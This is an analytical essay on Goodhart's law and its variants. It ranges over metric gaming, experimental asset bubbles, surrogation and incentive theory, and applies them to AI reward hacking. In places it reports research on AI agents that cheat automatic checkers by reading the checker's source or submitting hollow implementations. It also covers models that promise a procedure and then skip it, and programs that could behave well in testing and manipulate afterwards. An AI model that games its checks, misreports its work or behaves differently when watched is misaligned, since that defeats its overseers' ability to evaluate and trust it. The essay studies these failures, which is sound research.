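Without one, they call it adversarial misalignment. The agent knows which metric the regulator will select on, and prepares for it. They model the regulator's metric as

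M_R = G_R + X

where G_R is the regulator's goal and X is whatever else affects the metric. The agent, whose own goal is G_A, favours states where G_A × X is high. Selecting for a high M_R also selects for a high X, and the agent has arranged for X to be high in the states it wants. If X averages zero, the agent's strategy achieves nothing until the regulator starts selecting, so it is purely parasitic.

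Manheim (2018) gives the American energy company Enron as a real case in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. Some electricity grids set prices with an optimisation method whose criteria everyone knows. A power plant's owner can therefore schedule maintenance to shift prices in its favour, as Enron legally did.

When the regulator does offer an incentive, the agent's goal becomes G_A + M_R, and Manheim and Garrabrant call the result a cobra effect, after a story about a bounty on cobras in colonial India. In the normal kind, the agent finds a cause of the metric that the regulator overlooked. Breeding rats in Hanoi is an example. In the non-causal kind, the agent only selects, as when a school that receives money for high average marks admits the pupils with the best past marks but teaches no better.

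The regulator's own search may also produce the second agent. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large and varied enough set of possible programs or plans is bound to include some that behave strategically. Such a program might score well during testing and start manipulating only afterwards.

Garrabrant admits he has little to offer as a remedy. An employer can keep its metrics secret, but he doubts this would work against a superintelligent adversary. His other idea is to choose a very simple proxy and optimise it so hard that adversaries have no room to add anything. For example, someone who wants to reach Mars might look only for the fastest way there, because a plan that included a hidden scheme would take longer and so be rejected. He stresses that this is not a good plan.

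### The case for separate mechanisms

The best reason for keeping the variants apart is that some of their remedies contradict each other, so a regulator who knew only that it had "a Goodhart problem" wouldn't know whether to optimise the proxy more or less. It should choose the option with the highest score if noise is the only problem, but avoid that option if the danger is extremal failure. A simple proxy and hard optimisation might keep out adversaries, but they bring the extremal problem back. Garrabrant acknowledges this about his own example, since the fastest journey to Mars would probably involve acceleration that no human could survive.

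The variants also require different conditions. The firm with 1,000 applicants has no opponent, and its actions don't change the applicants. The windmill builder has no opponent either, but does change the wind. Changing the incentives would help in Hanoi but would not help the windmill builder.

The distinction helps explain a result from Gao and colleagues. As they trained models harder against a proxy for quality, true quality first rose and then fell. Normally distributed noise can't produce the fall, because under the formula above true value always rises with the score. So either the noise had a different distribution or a second mechanism was involved, and they think the cause was mostly extremal failure. They also calculate that collecting fresh feedback and retraining in several rounds should reduce the part of the loss that they attribute to extremal failure, but not the regressional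 part. The calculation relies on simplifying assumptions and they didn't run the experiment, but such a prediction would be hard to derive from a single-mechanism theory.

Demski and Garrabrant add that the four variants "work in very different ways" and tend to appear in a set order as optimisation increases: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. They give no measurements to support this order, and the rat bounty seems to contradict it, since residents of Hanoi deliberately exploited the proxy under quite ordinary pressure. The order may be a better guide to AI systems, where an adversary produced by the system's own search must be capable enough to plan.

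Goodhart's own case is hard to classify, but it supports the plural view because at least two mechanisms probably contributed. Garrabrant, who invented the labels, misapplied them when he called the adversarial variant the main mechanism behind the original law, since the British banks weren't gaming M3. The Bank of England's own reform broke the old equation, which is causal Goodhart by the definition he and Manheim later adopted. Part of the disappointment was also regressional, because luck played a part in which aggregate central banks chose.

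### One pressure that takes several routes

John and colleagues' theory suggests the reply that lying, cutting a causal link and going to extremes are different results of the same pressure. On this view, classifying the results separates cases that share a cause.

Manheim and Garrabrant's paper partly supports this reply. They write that adversarial agents create Goodhart effects "following any of the earlier paradigms", so the adversarial variant isn't really a fourth way for a proxy to fail. The player who lies about his height is carrying out metric manipulation in place of the regulator. "Adversarial" describes who made the relationship fail, not whether it failed through noise, an unfamiliar range or a broken causal link. Asking who and how separately would be clearer, and would give a grid with six boxes instead of a list of four.

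But the reply doesn't work for the categories with no second agent. The 1,000 applicants' true values and interview errors were fixed before the firm chose anyone, so no applicant changed in response to pressure. John and colleagues require that feedback has consequences for agents who can raise the proxy in several ways, but the applicants do nothing after the scoring. The pressure John and colleagues describe could unify the adversarial cases and training processes that repeatedly vary and select strategies, but it would still leave out a large part of what Manheim and Garrabrant classify.

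Gao and colleagues propose a different merger, describing causal Goodhart as "a generalization of regressional Goodhart". They also give an AI example of the causal kind, for which Garrabrant had been unable to think of a good one. If informative answers tend to be long, a model trained to predict human ratings may learn to reward length, and a system optimised against that model will then produce longer answers that are no better. They suggest that noise is a special case, because it also correlates with a high score without contributing to quality. They expect causal and regressional Goodhart to look alike in their experiments.

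The mechanisms may well look alike there, but Garrabrant's test can still separate them. The longest of several answers that a system wrote in the ordinary way will usually be more informative too, because informativeness is still what made it long. If someone trains the system to write at length, that reason no longer holds. Gao and colleagues tried both choosing the best of many answers and training the system, and found a broadly similar relationship between proxy and true quality. That hints that causal effects were small in their setting, though they didn't design the comparison to answer this question.

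### Whether selecting on noise belongs under the law

Regressional Goodhart is a doubtful member for another reason: the measure never gets worse. In the interview example, each extra point of score predicts half a point of true value both before and after the firm starts hiring. Goodhart's sentence requires a regularity to collapse and Strathern's requires a measure to stop being good, but neither happens here. Only the firm's expectation is wrong, if it took the score at face value.

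The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* raises this objection. It also says that any natural definition of "Goodhart" that includes the regressional kind is very broad, and that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful.

Manheim and Garrabrant could answer that the relationship does weaken among the cases the regulator selects, since the correlation between score and true value is about 0.71 across all applicants but only about 0.3 within the top 1% of scorers. The correlation is lower there because the top 1% covers a narrow range of scores. It is just as low within the bottom 1%, which nobody is selecting.

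So it makes more sense to treat the regressional effect as a baseline. An official should expect some decline in last year's top-scoring schools even if nobody cheated and teaching stayed the same. Only the decline beyond that needs a Goodhart explanation. This leaves the law with fewer mechanisms, but the extremal and causal ones still differ from each other.

### Several agents at once

Manheim's paper on multiparty dynamics extends the classification to systems where several agents optimise at once. It lists five ways these systems can fail.

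**Accidental steering** occurs when agents together push a system past a limit that none of them would reach alone. Suppose a fish population collapses if the total catch exceeds 100, and three fleets in different regions each raise their catch to 40. Each fleet sees healthy local stocks until the total reaches 120. Manheim also cites two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other and priced an unremarkable biology book at tens of millions of dollars. This is the closest example to a bubble in his paper, although the figure was only an asking price.

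**Coordination failure** can waste resources even when everybody wants the same thing. If two laboratories receive grant money in proportion to the effort they put into applying, each gets half whether both spend one week or five. When both spend five, each loses four weeks it could have spent on research.

In **adversarial optimisation**, an opponent exploits weaknesses in a victim's model. In one of Manheim's toy versions, the opponent knows which of the victim's measurements are noisiest and steers the victim towards them, deliberately worsening the regressional effect. Traders do something comparable when they make real trades to start a price movement and profit from those who follow it.

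**Input spoofing and filtering** means giving the victim false evidence or hiding true evidence. Examples are fake reviews, orders that a trader places and quickly cancels, and trades kept private so that others can't learn from them.

**Goal co-option** is more direct. The opponent gains control of the system the victim runs on and changes the victim's reward function, its output or the labels it learns from.

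Some of these failures stretch Goodhart's law a long way. The two laboratories' problem is that they have no agreement about how much effort to spend on applications, not that they have a bad proxy. An intruder who rewrites a reward function changes the measure directly instead of optimising it until it fails. Manheim presents the list as closely related failures and calls it conceptually complete, but he says it focuses on interactions between two parties and leaves out indirect manipulation through third parties.

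Manheim also traces all five failures to a common source, each agent's incomplete model of what the others will do. He uses poker to show how quickly such models become unmanageable. Even without betting, two players of Texas Hold'em face about 2.8 trillion possible situations, and three players face over a thousand times as many. A real player also has to interpret everyone else's bets. No model can include everything, so Manheim considers some failures of this kind inevitable wherever enough agents interact without coordinating.

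This is close to claiming a single cause, though it comes from an author of the taxonomy that lists several. But every prediction relies on an incomplete model, including the predictions that turn out well, and no regulator can avoid this. Incomplete models help explain why failures keep occurring somewhere, but not why one proxy fails while another keeps working.

### How papers from 2026 use the labels

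If the four variants were well-defined mechanisms, researchers should be able to agree on which one they are looking at. Recent work on AI suggests that they can't yet.

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, apply the labels to records of AI agents attempting command-line tasks, often by cheating the automatic checker. They define the regressional variant as a correlation that degrades under optimisation pressure. This definition fits almost any Goodhart effect except the original regressional one, in which the overall correlation holds. Their extremal variant begins when further optimisation makes the true result worse, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant only require the relationship between proxy and goal to be different at extreme values. They also call a failure adversarial when an optimiser actively exploits the gap between proxy and goal, and they don't mention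 a separate regulator.

These changes affect how they classify cases. The largest group they discuss is 2,243 attempts with hollow implementations, which pass the checker without doing the real work. They label this group extremal, but a pass is not an extreme score, since honest solutions pass too. Under the original definitions, these attempts look more like metric manipulation by an agent, or a normal cobra effect. They classify reading the checker's source code to extract the expected answers as adversarial, and following the wording of an instruction while violating its intent as causal. One could defend each choice, but the original definitions would probably put all three behaviors in the same group.

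*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) uses "regressional" in yet another sense. An AI system told to open fifty files one at a time promises to do so, then processes them in a single batch. Shin attributes this partly to training that rewards the text of an answer without observing the behaviour behind it, and calls that regressional Goodhart. An unobserved part of the goal can act like noise, as Manheim and Garrabrant allow. But in Shin's tests, six mostly older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, followed the procedure in none of 60 default sessions, whereas random noise would have produced some successes. Removing the tools that made the shortcut possible raised compliance to about 75%, which also suggests a systematic incentive.

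*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) cites the taxonomy for the opposite of the taxonomy's thesis, listing it among the sources for a failure mode "unified under Goodhart's Law". An earlier summary by Thomas and Uminsky, in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2020), keeps both ideas by describing four distinct failure modes contained in the law. Mateusz proposes a rival scheme in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, which sorts the causes by the three features in the title.

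This disagreement shows that the label on a case is weak evidence about what caused it. It doesn't show that there is only one mechanism, because people can misuse a real distinction. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, similarly treats familiar AI failures as only candidate matches for the four categories. According to the survey, the categories help researchers design tests but can't establish the mechanism behind an observed failure.

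Even Demski and Garrabrant are unsure how to classify one important kind of reward hacking, in which an AI system takes control of the signal that rewards it. They suggest that it could be extremal, because ordinary actions never involve seizing the signal but the highest-scoring ones might. It could also be causal, because seizing the signal is an intervention that breaks its link to the behaviour it was supposed to track. They leave open whether it is one of the four types, a fifth type or "something all its own".

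Belenky and colleagues want every recorded hack annotated with its variant, and point out that each variant implies a different remedy. But if annotators work from different definitions, a developer could apply the wrong remedy. For AI systems, at least, developers can run experiments instead of relying on labels. They can train less hard and see whether the problem disappears, as it should if the cause is extremal. To look for a causal failure, they can compare answers from a system trained to score highly with the highest-scoring answers from an untrained one. If both sets of answers do equally well on the real goal at the same score, training probably hasn't broken a causal link.

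## The view that each is an error of judgement of its own kind

On the third view, metric gaming, reward hacking and bubbles come from unrelated errors of judgement. Psychologists, management scholars and economists have studied such errors separately and explain them differently. If this view is right, correcting each error should end the failure it causes, even when the incentives or the market's rules stay the same. Experiments can test this.

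### Mistaking the measure for the thing

Suppose a hotel chain wants satisfied guests and measures satisfaction with a survey. Its managers may start to talk about the score as if it were satisfaction, and approve anything that raises the score. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, call this mistake **surrogation**. A manager who surrogates isn't cheating, and may sincerely believe the guests are happier.

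Their explanation draws on a theory by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, in which people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, it is hard to know whether guests are satisfied but easy to look up last month's score. Choi and colleagues predicted that managers would surrogate more when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim than when it depended on several. Two experiments supported the prediction. Managers who see several scores for one aim are probably less likely to forget that none of them is the aim itself.

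The same researchers then tested whether managers surrogate less when they have a say in the strategy. Managers who helped choose it did surrogate less, but deliberating about it made no detectable difference. Helping to choose a strategy need not change what a higher score is worth to the manager, so incentives alone don't easily explain this result.

The experimental paper *Surrogation* finds that the mere presence of a measure is enough to make people lose sight of a goal, even when their pay doesn't depend on the measure. This can therefore happen without the pressure that John and colleagues describe, since their theory applies only when scores have consequences for the agents. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* adds some evidence from brain scans. Brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded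 more to phrases about measures than to phrases about strategy. This fits the idea that measures are easier to think about, but it doesn't show that people mistake them for the strategy.

Surrogation better explains why a regulator keeps trusting a bad score than why agents game one. The Hanoi residents who cut off rats' tails and let the rats go can't have confused tails with dead rats, because their trick depended on knowing the difference.

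### Rewarding one thing while hoping for another

Steven Kerr, an American management scholar, attributed the mistake to whoever sets the rewards. In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), he described an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately and judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. People complain when they are paid too little but usually not when they are paid too much, so new employees soon learned to pay whenever they were in doubt.

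In Kerr's account, the employees understand the system well, but the managers misjudge what they are encouraging. He blamed this partly on a fascination with criteria that look objective and partly on attention to whatever behaviour is easiest to see. His diagnosis also fits an engineer who rewards passed tests while hoping for working software, even if the AI system has no mistaken beliefs.

Not all of Kerr's cases are errors, however. He also listed hypocrisy among the causes, since some people who claim to hope for B are content with A. A company might also know that complaints are a lopsided measure but be unable to afford a better one. Calling its choice a mistake requires showing that a better option was available, and the limits on what regulators can observe suggest that often none is.

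### Bubbles when everyone can calculate the value

Outside the laboratory, nobody can be sure what a house or a share was worth at the time, so it is hard to prove that buyers misjudged it. Smith, Suchanek and Williams (1988), in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*, avoided this problem by creating an asset whose value every trader could work out. A share paid a dividend at the end of each of 15 trading periods (30 in some versions), all the traders knew the odds of each possible dividend, and nothing else gave the share any value. If the average dividend is 24 cents, for example, a share is worth $3.60 with 15 payments to come and 24 cents with one.

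The correct price therefore falls every period on a known schedule, but in 14 of 22 experiments prices formed a bubble above it and then crashed. Experience made bubbles less common. Smith and colleagues found that prices seemed to settle early on the rational path in four of 26 experiments, all of which used experienced traders.

They also looked at what predicted the next price. If everyone priced shares by their remaining dividends, the price would drop each period by one expected dividend, whatever traders had bid before. Instead the results fitted

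change in price = −(expected dividend) + b × (bids − offers in the previous period)

with b greater than zero. When bids outnumbered offers in one period, the price tended to do better than the schedule in the next. This suggests that traders were responding to hopes of a rising price and not only to dividends.

A trader who understands the dividends might still overpay for a share, expecting to resell it to somebody who will pay even more. To test this, Lei, Noussair and Plott (2001), in *Nonspeculative bubbles in experimental asset markets*, ran markets in which nobody could buy a share and resell it. Bubbles and crashes still appeared, so they concluded that the traders' own behaviour was partly irrational. They also found that much of the trading in ordinary laboratory bubbles happens because participants have nothing else to do. Trading for that reason is also a kind of error, but we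 may learn little from it about people who buy houses.

Tucker and Xu (2024), in *Nonspeculative bubbles revisited*, repeated the design without resale and got bubbles again. But they argue that preventing resale introduced other features that may have pushed prices up. This could happen because participants who are only allowed to buy have no other way to take part in the market. The experiment shows that laboratory bubbles don't need speculation, but it is weaker evidence that confusion causes ordinary bubbles.

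*Thar She Bursts* (Kirchler, Huber and Stöckl, 2012) provides better evidence for confusion. Its questionnaire showed that participants expected the share's value to stay constant, when it was actually falling. This was a natural assumption, because most shares in real companies don't lose value with every dividend. When the experimenters described the shares as stock in a gold mine that would run out, and changed nothing else, mispricing fell significantly, as the error view would predict.

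But bubbles can form even when an asset's fundamental value doesn't fall, and experience doesn't always prevent them. In *Experience Does Not Eliminate Bubbles* (2021), Kopányi-Peuker and Weber had participants trade in the same kind of market three times and varied how much they knew about the fundamental value. Large bubbles appeared in every version and did not disappear with repetition.

### Expecting a rise to continue

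Another possible error behind bubbles is **extrapolative expectations**, the habit of forecasting future returns from recent ones. Someone who has just seen house prices rise by 10% expects another large rise and buys a house, which helps push prices up further.

The best-known survey evidence comes from Greenwood and Shleifer's *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (2014), which compared six sources of data on what investors expected from the stock market between 1963 and 2011. Investors were most optimistic after the market had risen and when prices were already high, but standard statistical models implied low future returns at those times.

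In surrogation, the hotel manager stops asking about guests' satisfaction because the score has taken its place, whereas in extrapolation, the house buyer makes a forecast but does it badly. Teaching one of them to avoid their mistake would not help the other, which supports the claim that these are separate errors.

Surveys can't show how much of a boom is due to extrapolation, because people don't always act on what they tell interviewers. Ouyang and Sui (2026) note in *Dissecting AI Trading* that earlier research on human investors found that those who expect higher returns hold more shares, but the link is surprisingly weak.

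### Language models as traders

If bubbles come from human psychology, markets without humans should have fewer of them. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 markets of human traders with markets of AI agents running on large language models. Each trader started with 100 units of cash and four shares. Each period, a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and cash earned 5% interest. After 30 periods, the experimenters redeemed every share for 14. The average dividend of 0.7 equals the interest on 14 units of cash, so a share was worth 14 throughout.

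In the human markets, the average price was typically about 21 units away from the share's value of 14 (a mean squared distance of about 430). That gap was larger than the value itself, even though the value never changed and the instructions gave the redemption price. For each of six language models, the researchers ran three markets with 20 copies of the model. The typical gap was under one unit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and about five for GPT-3.5, the largest of the six. Grok-2 produced a modest bubble and crash, while Gemini 1.5 Pro traded below the share's value for a time, which also made little sense.

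This comparison supports the error view because different kinds of traders worked under nearly the same market rules. Interest and dividends would have raised the average trader's cash from 100 to roughly 620 by the end, for people and programs alike. The spare cash may allow a bubble to grow, but it evidently doesn't create one by itself. However, people had 20 seconds to enter their orders and did a separate task about risk between rounds, while the AI agents could write notes to themselves, so part of the difference in results may come from haste.

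Ouyang and Sui later tested 14 models in a similar market with 20 periods and found far more variation among them. The mean squared distance from the correct price was 0.001 for DeepSeek V3 and 106 for GPT-4o Mini. It was 114 for Meta's Llama 3.1 but only 0.05 for the later Llama 3.3, so a result from one version of a model is weak evidence about the next.

The agents also extrapolated. After a 10% price rise, they forecast about six percentage points more growth over the next ten periods than they otherwise would have, although nothing about the share's value justified this. Ouyang and Sui then changed the agents' instructions but kept the rules the same. Telling the agents to chase rising prices made bubbles larger, and telling them to concentrate on fundamental value made bubbles smaller. How traders think can therefore affect the size of a bubble, at least for agents that follow instructions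 this closely.

Even so, some of these agents may not have misjudged the value. Ouyang and Sui had another AI model score the agents' written reasoning for 20 possible causes of bubbles. While prices were above 14, the agents wrote more about shares being overpriced but still worth buying to sell on later. Ouyang and Sui conclude from this that agents often join a bubble knowingly. An agent's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its order, although here it did predict the orders fairly well.

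Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, used a different kind of market, in which six participants only forecast prices and a formula does the trading:

price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

The average dividend here is 3 and the interest rate is 5%, so the fundamental value is 3/0.05 = 60. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98. The price therefore falls back to 60 if participants expect no further rise, and a bubble can grow only if they expect it to keep growing. Even so, five of six earlier human markets of this kind produced bubbles, which Saxena and colleagues define as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row.

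The researchers ran markets with 15 models, mostly using six copies of a single model. Five models formed bubbles, three forecast the fundamental value or very close to it, and the other seven avoided bubbles but made systematic errors. The models that formed bubbles tended to have middling ability. Weaker models didn't extrapolate in a way that could sustain a bubble, and the strongest ones calculated the fundamental value. Qwen3-14B formed bubbles in every run when it reasoned before answering, and in none when the researchers switched its reasoning off. So more reasoning doesn't always remove the error, and may even make it possible.

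Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, found that language models in classic herding experiments relied mainly on their own information and followed the crowd less than people do. Explicit guidance could still induce the models to herd.

These experiments show that bubbles can form without humans or human emotions, but they can't rule out that bubbles need human habits of thought, because language models learn from human writing. Ouyang and Sui suggest that the models' extrapolation comes from that writing. Better evidence on this point comes from simulations with much simpler traders. Using programs that have almost no intelligence and follow a few basic rules, economists have reproduced bubbles and crashes like those in laboratory experiments. These programs can misprice an asset even though they have no beliefs that anyone could correct.

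### Bad science without bad scientists

Metric gaming in science is a similar test of the view that each failure is its own error of judgement. Universities and funders reward publications, and many published findings turn out to be false. Someone who holds this view would blame scientists who misunderstand statistics, or committees that mistake a long list of papers for good research.

Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath built a model in which neither mistake is necessary, in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016). Each laboratory in the model has a level of effort, e, and a level of statistical power, W, which is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Its chance of "finding" an effect that doesn't exist is

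false positive rate = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e)

With statistical power (W) at 0.8 and effort (e) at 75, the false positive rate is 5%. If effort drops to 1, the rate rises to 67%. If one in ten of the hypotheses that laboratories test is true, this drop in effort raises the share of positive findings that are false from 36% to 88%.

Careful work takes time, so a laboratory that puts in less effort can test more hypotheses and publish more positive results. As older laboratories close, the ones that publish most are most likely to produce successors, which inherit their methods with small random changes. Over many generations, effort falls and false findings multiply. Replicating earlier results slows the decline but doesn't stop it.

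The laboratories in the model have no beliefs about statistics, and none of them decides to use sloppy methods. These methods spread because the people who use them get more jobs and train more students. Hiring committees may not be making an error of judgement either when they count papers instead of reading them. A committee with 200 applicants may have no practical way to judge the quality of every paper, and one that hires more carefully won't change the methods that other universities reward.

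A model shows only that something could happen, and this one assumes that careless work produces more publications. But Smaldino and McElreath also collected reviews of statistical power in the behavioural sciences spanning about 60 years, and found that power had not improved, even though statisticians had repeatedly explained why low power makes results unreliable. If ignorance were the main cause, those explanations should have helped more.

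### When following an error pays

An error can start a failure that other people then have good reasons to continue. The clearest example comes from Saxena and colleagues, whose market pays participants for accurate price forecasts and pays nothing for forecasts that are off by more than 7. Suppose five of them keep forecasting 500. If the sixth forecasts 60, the asset's true value, the formula gives a price of about 409 and the sixth earns nothing. Once the others have made the error, knowing the true value doesn't help the sixth participant predict the price. The most accurate forecast they can make is about 475.

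The researchers put one stronger model into markets with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had both forecast the fundamental value, or very nearly, when they traded only with copies of themselves. Among the Qwen agents they began the same way, then abandoned that forecast and followed the trend. Gemini-3-Flash did so by predicting what the others would predict. It earned 535.5 per period on average, compared with 387.9 for the Qwen agents beside it, and the bubbles in its markets rose and burst faster than in markets of Qwen agents alone. GPT-5 Mini adapted more cautiously, and its markets had slower bubbles. (Gemini-3-Flash may have had an unfair advantage, because it recognised the published experiment and sometimes mentioned the price formula, which the instructions left out.)

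In another test, six different models traded together. Only two of them formed bubbles in markets of their own, yet about half of the 50 mixed runs produced one. Saxena and colleagues tried only one such mixture, and a market that pays for accurate forecasts gives participants an unusually strong reason to agree with each other. Still, the theory that every trader makes a separate mistake doesn't fit these results, because some agents were wrong about the value and others did better by joining them.

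Metric gaming can work in the same way. The French officials in Hanoi mistakenly assumed that a tail meant a dead rat. Breeding rats was then a sensible way for residents to earn money, and would have stayed so until somebody changed the payments. At Kerr's insurance company, employees who had worked out which errors brought complaints taught new colleagues to pay doubtful claims. The new employees could keep the practice going even if every manager who had designed the system had left.

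The original error may therefore differ in each case, as the third view says, while the reasons it lasts are more alike. So correcting beliefs isn't the only way to stop a failure. In one set of laboratory markets based on Smith and colleagues' design, bubbles and crashes did not appear when traders couldn't buy with borrowed money but could sell short (sell borrowed shares to profit if the price falls). Short selling let traders who thought the price was too high push it down, even if others still believed it would rise.

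## Whether one formal model covers firms and AI training

An error can outlast the person who made it if others profit from it, so a theory of these failures must explain how agents respond to a flawed reward. Economists developed such an explanation for employees in the early 1990s. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied it to AI systems and claimed to prove that reward hacking is inevitable.

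### Dividing ten hours between two tasks

The economic model comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which discusses an American dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Standard models of pay couldn't represent this objection because they gave the agent one task, and a bonus could only make the agent do more of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the agent several tasks, so a bonus also affects how the agent divides attention among them.

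Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week to divide between basic skills, which the test measures, and creative thinking, which it doesn't. The value to the pupils is

value = √(hours on basic skills) + √(hours on creative thinking)

so each extra hour on a task adds less than the one before.

| What the teacher does | Basic skills | Creative thinking | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits ten hours evenly | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
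| Gives the measured task double weight | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| Does only the measured task | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| Works four hours with no bonus | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |

An even split of her time is best. A teacher who gives basic skills double weight because of the bonus spends four times as long on them as on creative thinking. This causes **distortion**, a result worse than the best attainable. But if she would have worked only four hours without the bonus, it causes no **harm**, a result worse than the starting point. Even the teacher who abandons creative thinking does more for her pupils than she did before.

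An even split of H hours is worth √(2H), so dropping creative thinking does harm only if she would have worked more than five hours without a bonus. The 8–2 split does harm only if she would have worked more than nine.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people are happy to work up to some limit without an incentive, whereas models of pay usually assume that nobody will. Within that limit, people divide their hours however the employer asks. Beyond it, an extra hour is equally burdensome whichever task it goes to. If one task earns a bonus, however small, workers will then give it all their attention unless something else rewards the other task.

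This can be disastrous if the neglected task is essential. Suppose the value were √(basic skills × creative thinking), so that either is worthless without the other. Four unpaid hours, split evenly, would be worth 2, while ten hours on basic skills alone would be worth nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage then beats any bonus, even if the agent doesn't mind risk and the bonus would make him work much longer.

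When tasks compete less completely, the best bonus on the measured task, for an agent who doesn't mind risk, is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks is worth to the employer. C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is the rate at which effort on the unmeasured task raises the cost of further effort on that same task. If the tasks don't interact, C₁₂ is zero and the employer can ignore the unmeasured task when setting the bonus. If they compete, the bonus should be smaller, and if they help each other, it should be larger.

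Some real contracts fit the model. Home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, though delays are common and disruptive, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that commercial work is more standardised, so the buyer can check its quality and the builder can't save time by doing poor work. They concede that the difference could also arise because homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would cancel any deadline. The contracts are therefore only weak evidence for the model.

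In this model, an employer who understands the situation never suffers harm, because paying no bonus is always an option. Harm therefore occurs only if a regulator misjudges how agents will respond or can't change the reward. Incentive theory explains why a flawed bonus distorts effort, but explaining why anyone pays a harmful one requires a further assumption, such as that managers are mistaken, as Kerr describes.

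### Baker's angle between measure and value

A measure can also mislead by giving every task the wrong weight. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992), the economist George Baker studied a related problem, where a flawed measure leads agents to put their effort into the wrong situations. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their model covers this if the same action in two situations counts as two tasks.

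Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, went on to describe any performance measure by two properties, its distortion and its risk. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out a simple version without the risk. An agent chooses how much of two actions to take, a₁ and a₂:

true contribution = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + luck

measured performance = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + other luck

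The agent's effort costs ½a₁² + ½a₂², and the employer pays a bonus of b per unit of measured performance. The agent then chooses a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂, in proportion to the measure's weights and not to the employer's. The best bonus is

b* = (|f| / |g|) × cos θ

where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the two lists of weights, drawn as arrows, and θ is the angle between the arrows. Under these assumptions, the best bonus achieves a share cos²θ of the gain that a perfect measure would allow. If both actions are equally valuable and the measure counts only one, the angle is 45 degrees and half the gain is lost. At 60 degrees three quarters is lost, and at 90 degrees the measure is useless for paying people.

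Braganza used the same cosine to represent the information a proxy carries about a goal, so his simulation of competing professionals shares some mathematics with this model of pay.

A bonus of more than twice b* leaves the employer and agent together worse off than no bonus. The agent's true contribution still rises with the bonus, but the cost of the effort rises faster. The teacher's case is different because time spent on one task is taken from the other. Gibbons points out that his simple cost formula leaves out this competition for attention.

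Baker used the model to argue that the quality of a measure depends on which actions it encourages, and that even a strong past correlation with the employer's goal can be a poor guide to that. For example, a company's share price and a division's earnings may move together mainly because both follow the business cycle. A manager paid on earnings could still raise them by neglecting the long term.

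This explains how a measure can degrade once people are paid according to it. In *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006) recount Baker's example of a school system that gives standardised tests but doesn't use the scores to motivate teachers. The scores are informative, but paying teachers for them would encourage teaching to the test. Kaarbøe and Olsen add that teachers may have a reason to teach to the test even without a bonus, if good scores lead to a later pay rise or a better class. They also show that a distorted measure is sometimes an advantage because it can offset the incentives created by another distorted signal. When agents care about several signals at once, a measure's usefulness therefore depends on more than its angle.

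### Wang and Huang's version for AI systems

Wang and Huang treat the developer as the employer, the AI system as the employee and the reward used in training as the pay scheme. They begin with five axioms, the first four of which they think no alignment researcher should be able to deny:

- The quality of an output has at least two dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity.
- Evaluation reports fewer dimensions than there are.
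- The system's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The system has limited resources, such as computing time.
- Each tool that a system can use adds a dimension of quality, and so do some pairs of tools.

They then assume that the system divides its effort as if it were maximising a weighted sum of qualities. The weights are

measured dimension: λr + (1 − λ)w

unmeasured dimension: (1 − λ)w

where w is how much the developer values the dimension and r is how much the evaluation rewards it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives behaviour, as opposed to the developer's own goals, which the system has partly absorbed. If w and r are 1 for each measured task and λ is 0.5, the weights on the teacher's two tasks are 1 and 0.5, which gives the 8–2 split again.

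The main proposition is that the system puts too little effort into every unmeasured dimension, and the result is worse than the best attainable. The proof is sound given these weights. Unmeasured dimensions keep only a fraction 1 − λ of their proper weight, measured ones keep more, and total effort is fixed, so effort must move from the unmeasured dimensions to the measured ones.

Chaigneau (2026) argues that companies do best to hire managers who personally care about whatever the company measures badly. The company can then pay large bonuses for what it measures well and rely on the manager's own preferences for the rest. This may be why some companies with environmental commitments hire environmentally minded chief executives but barely pay them for environmental results. In Wang and Huang's terms, such a manager gives the unmeasured task extra weight, whereas the AI system in their model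 can at best share the developer's weights.

### What the axioms don't prove

The proposition does not follow from the axioms alone. Suppose the teacher were evaluated by one number, the true value of her work to her pupils. That would satisfy the axiom about evaluation, because one number is fewer than two dimensions, but she would still split her hours evenly, so there would be no distortion.

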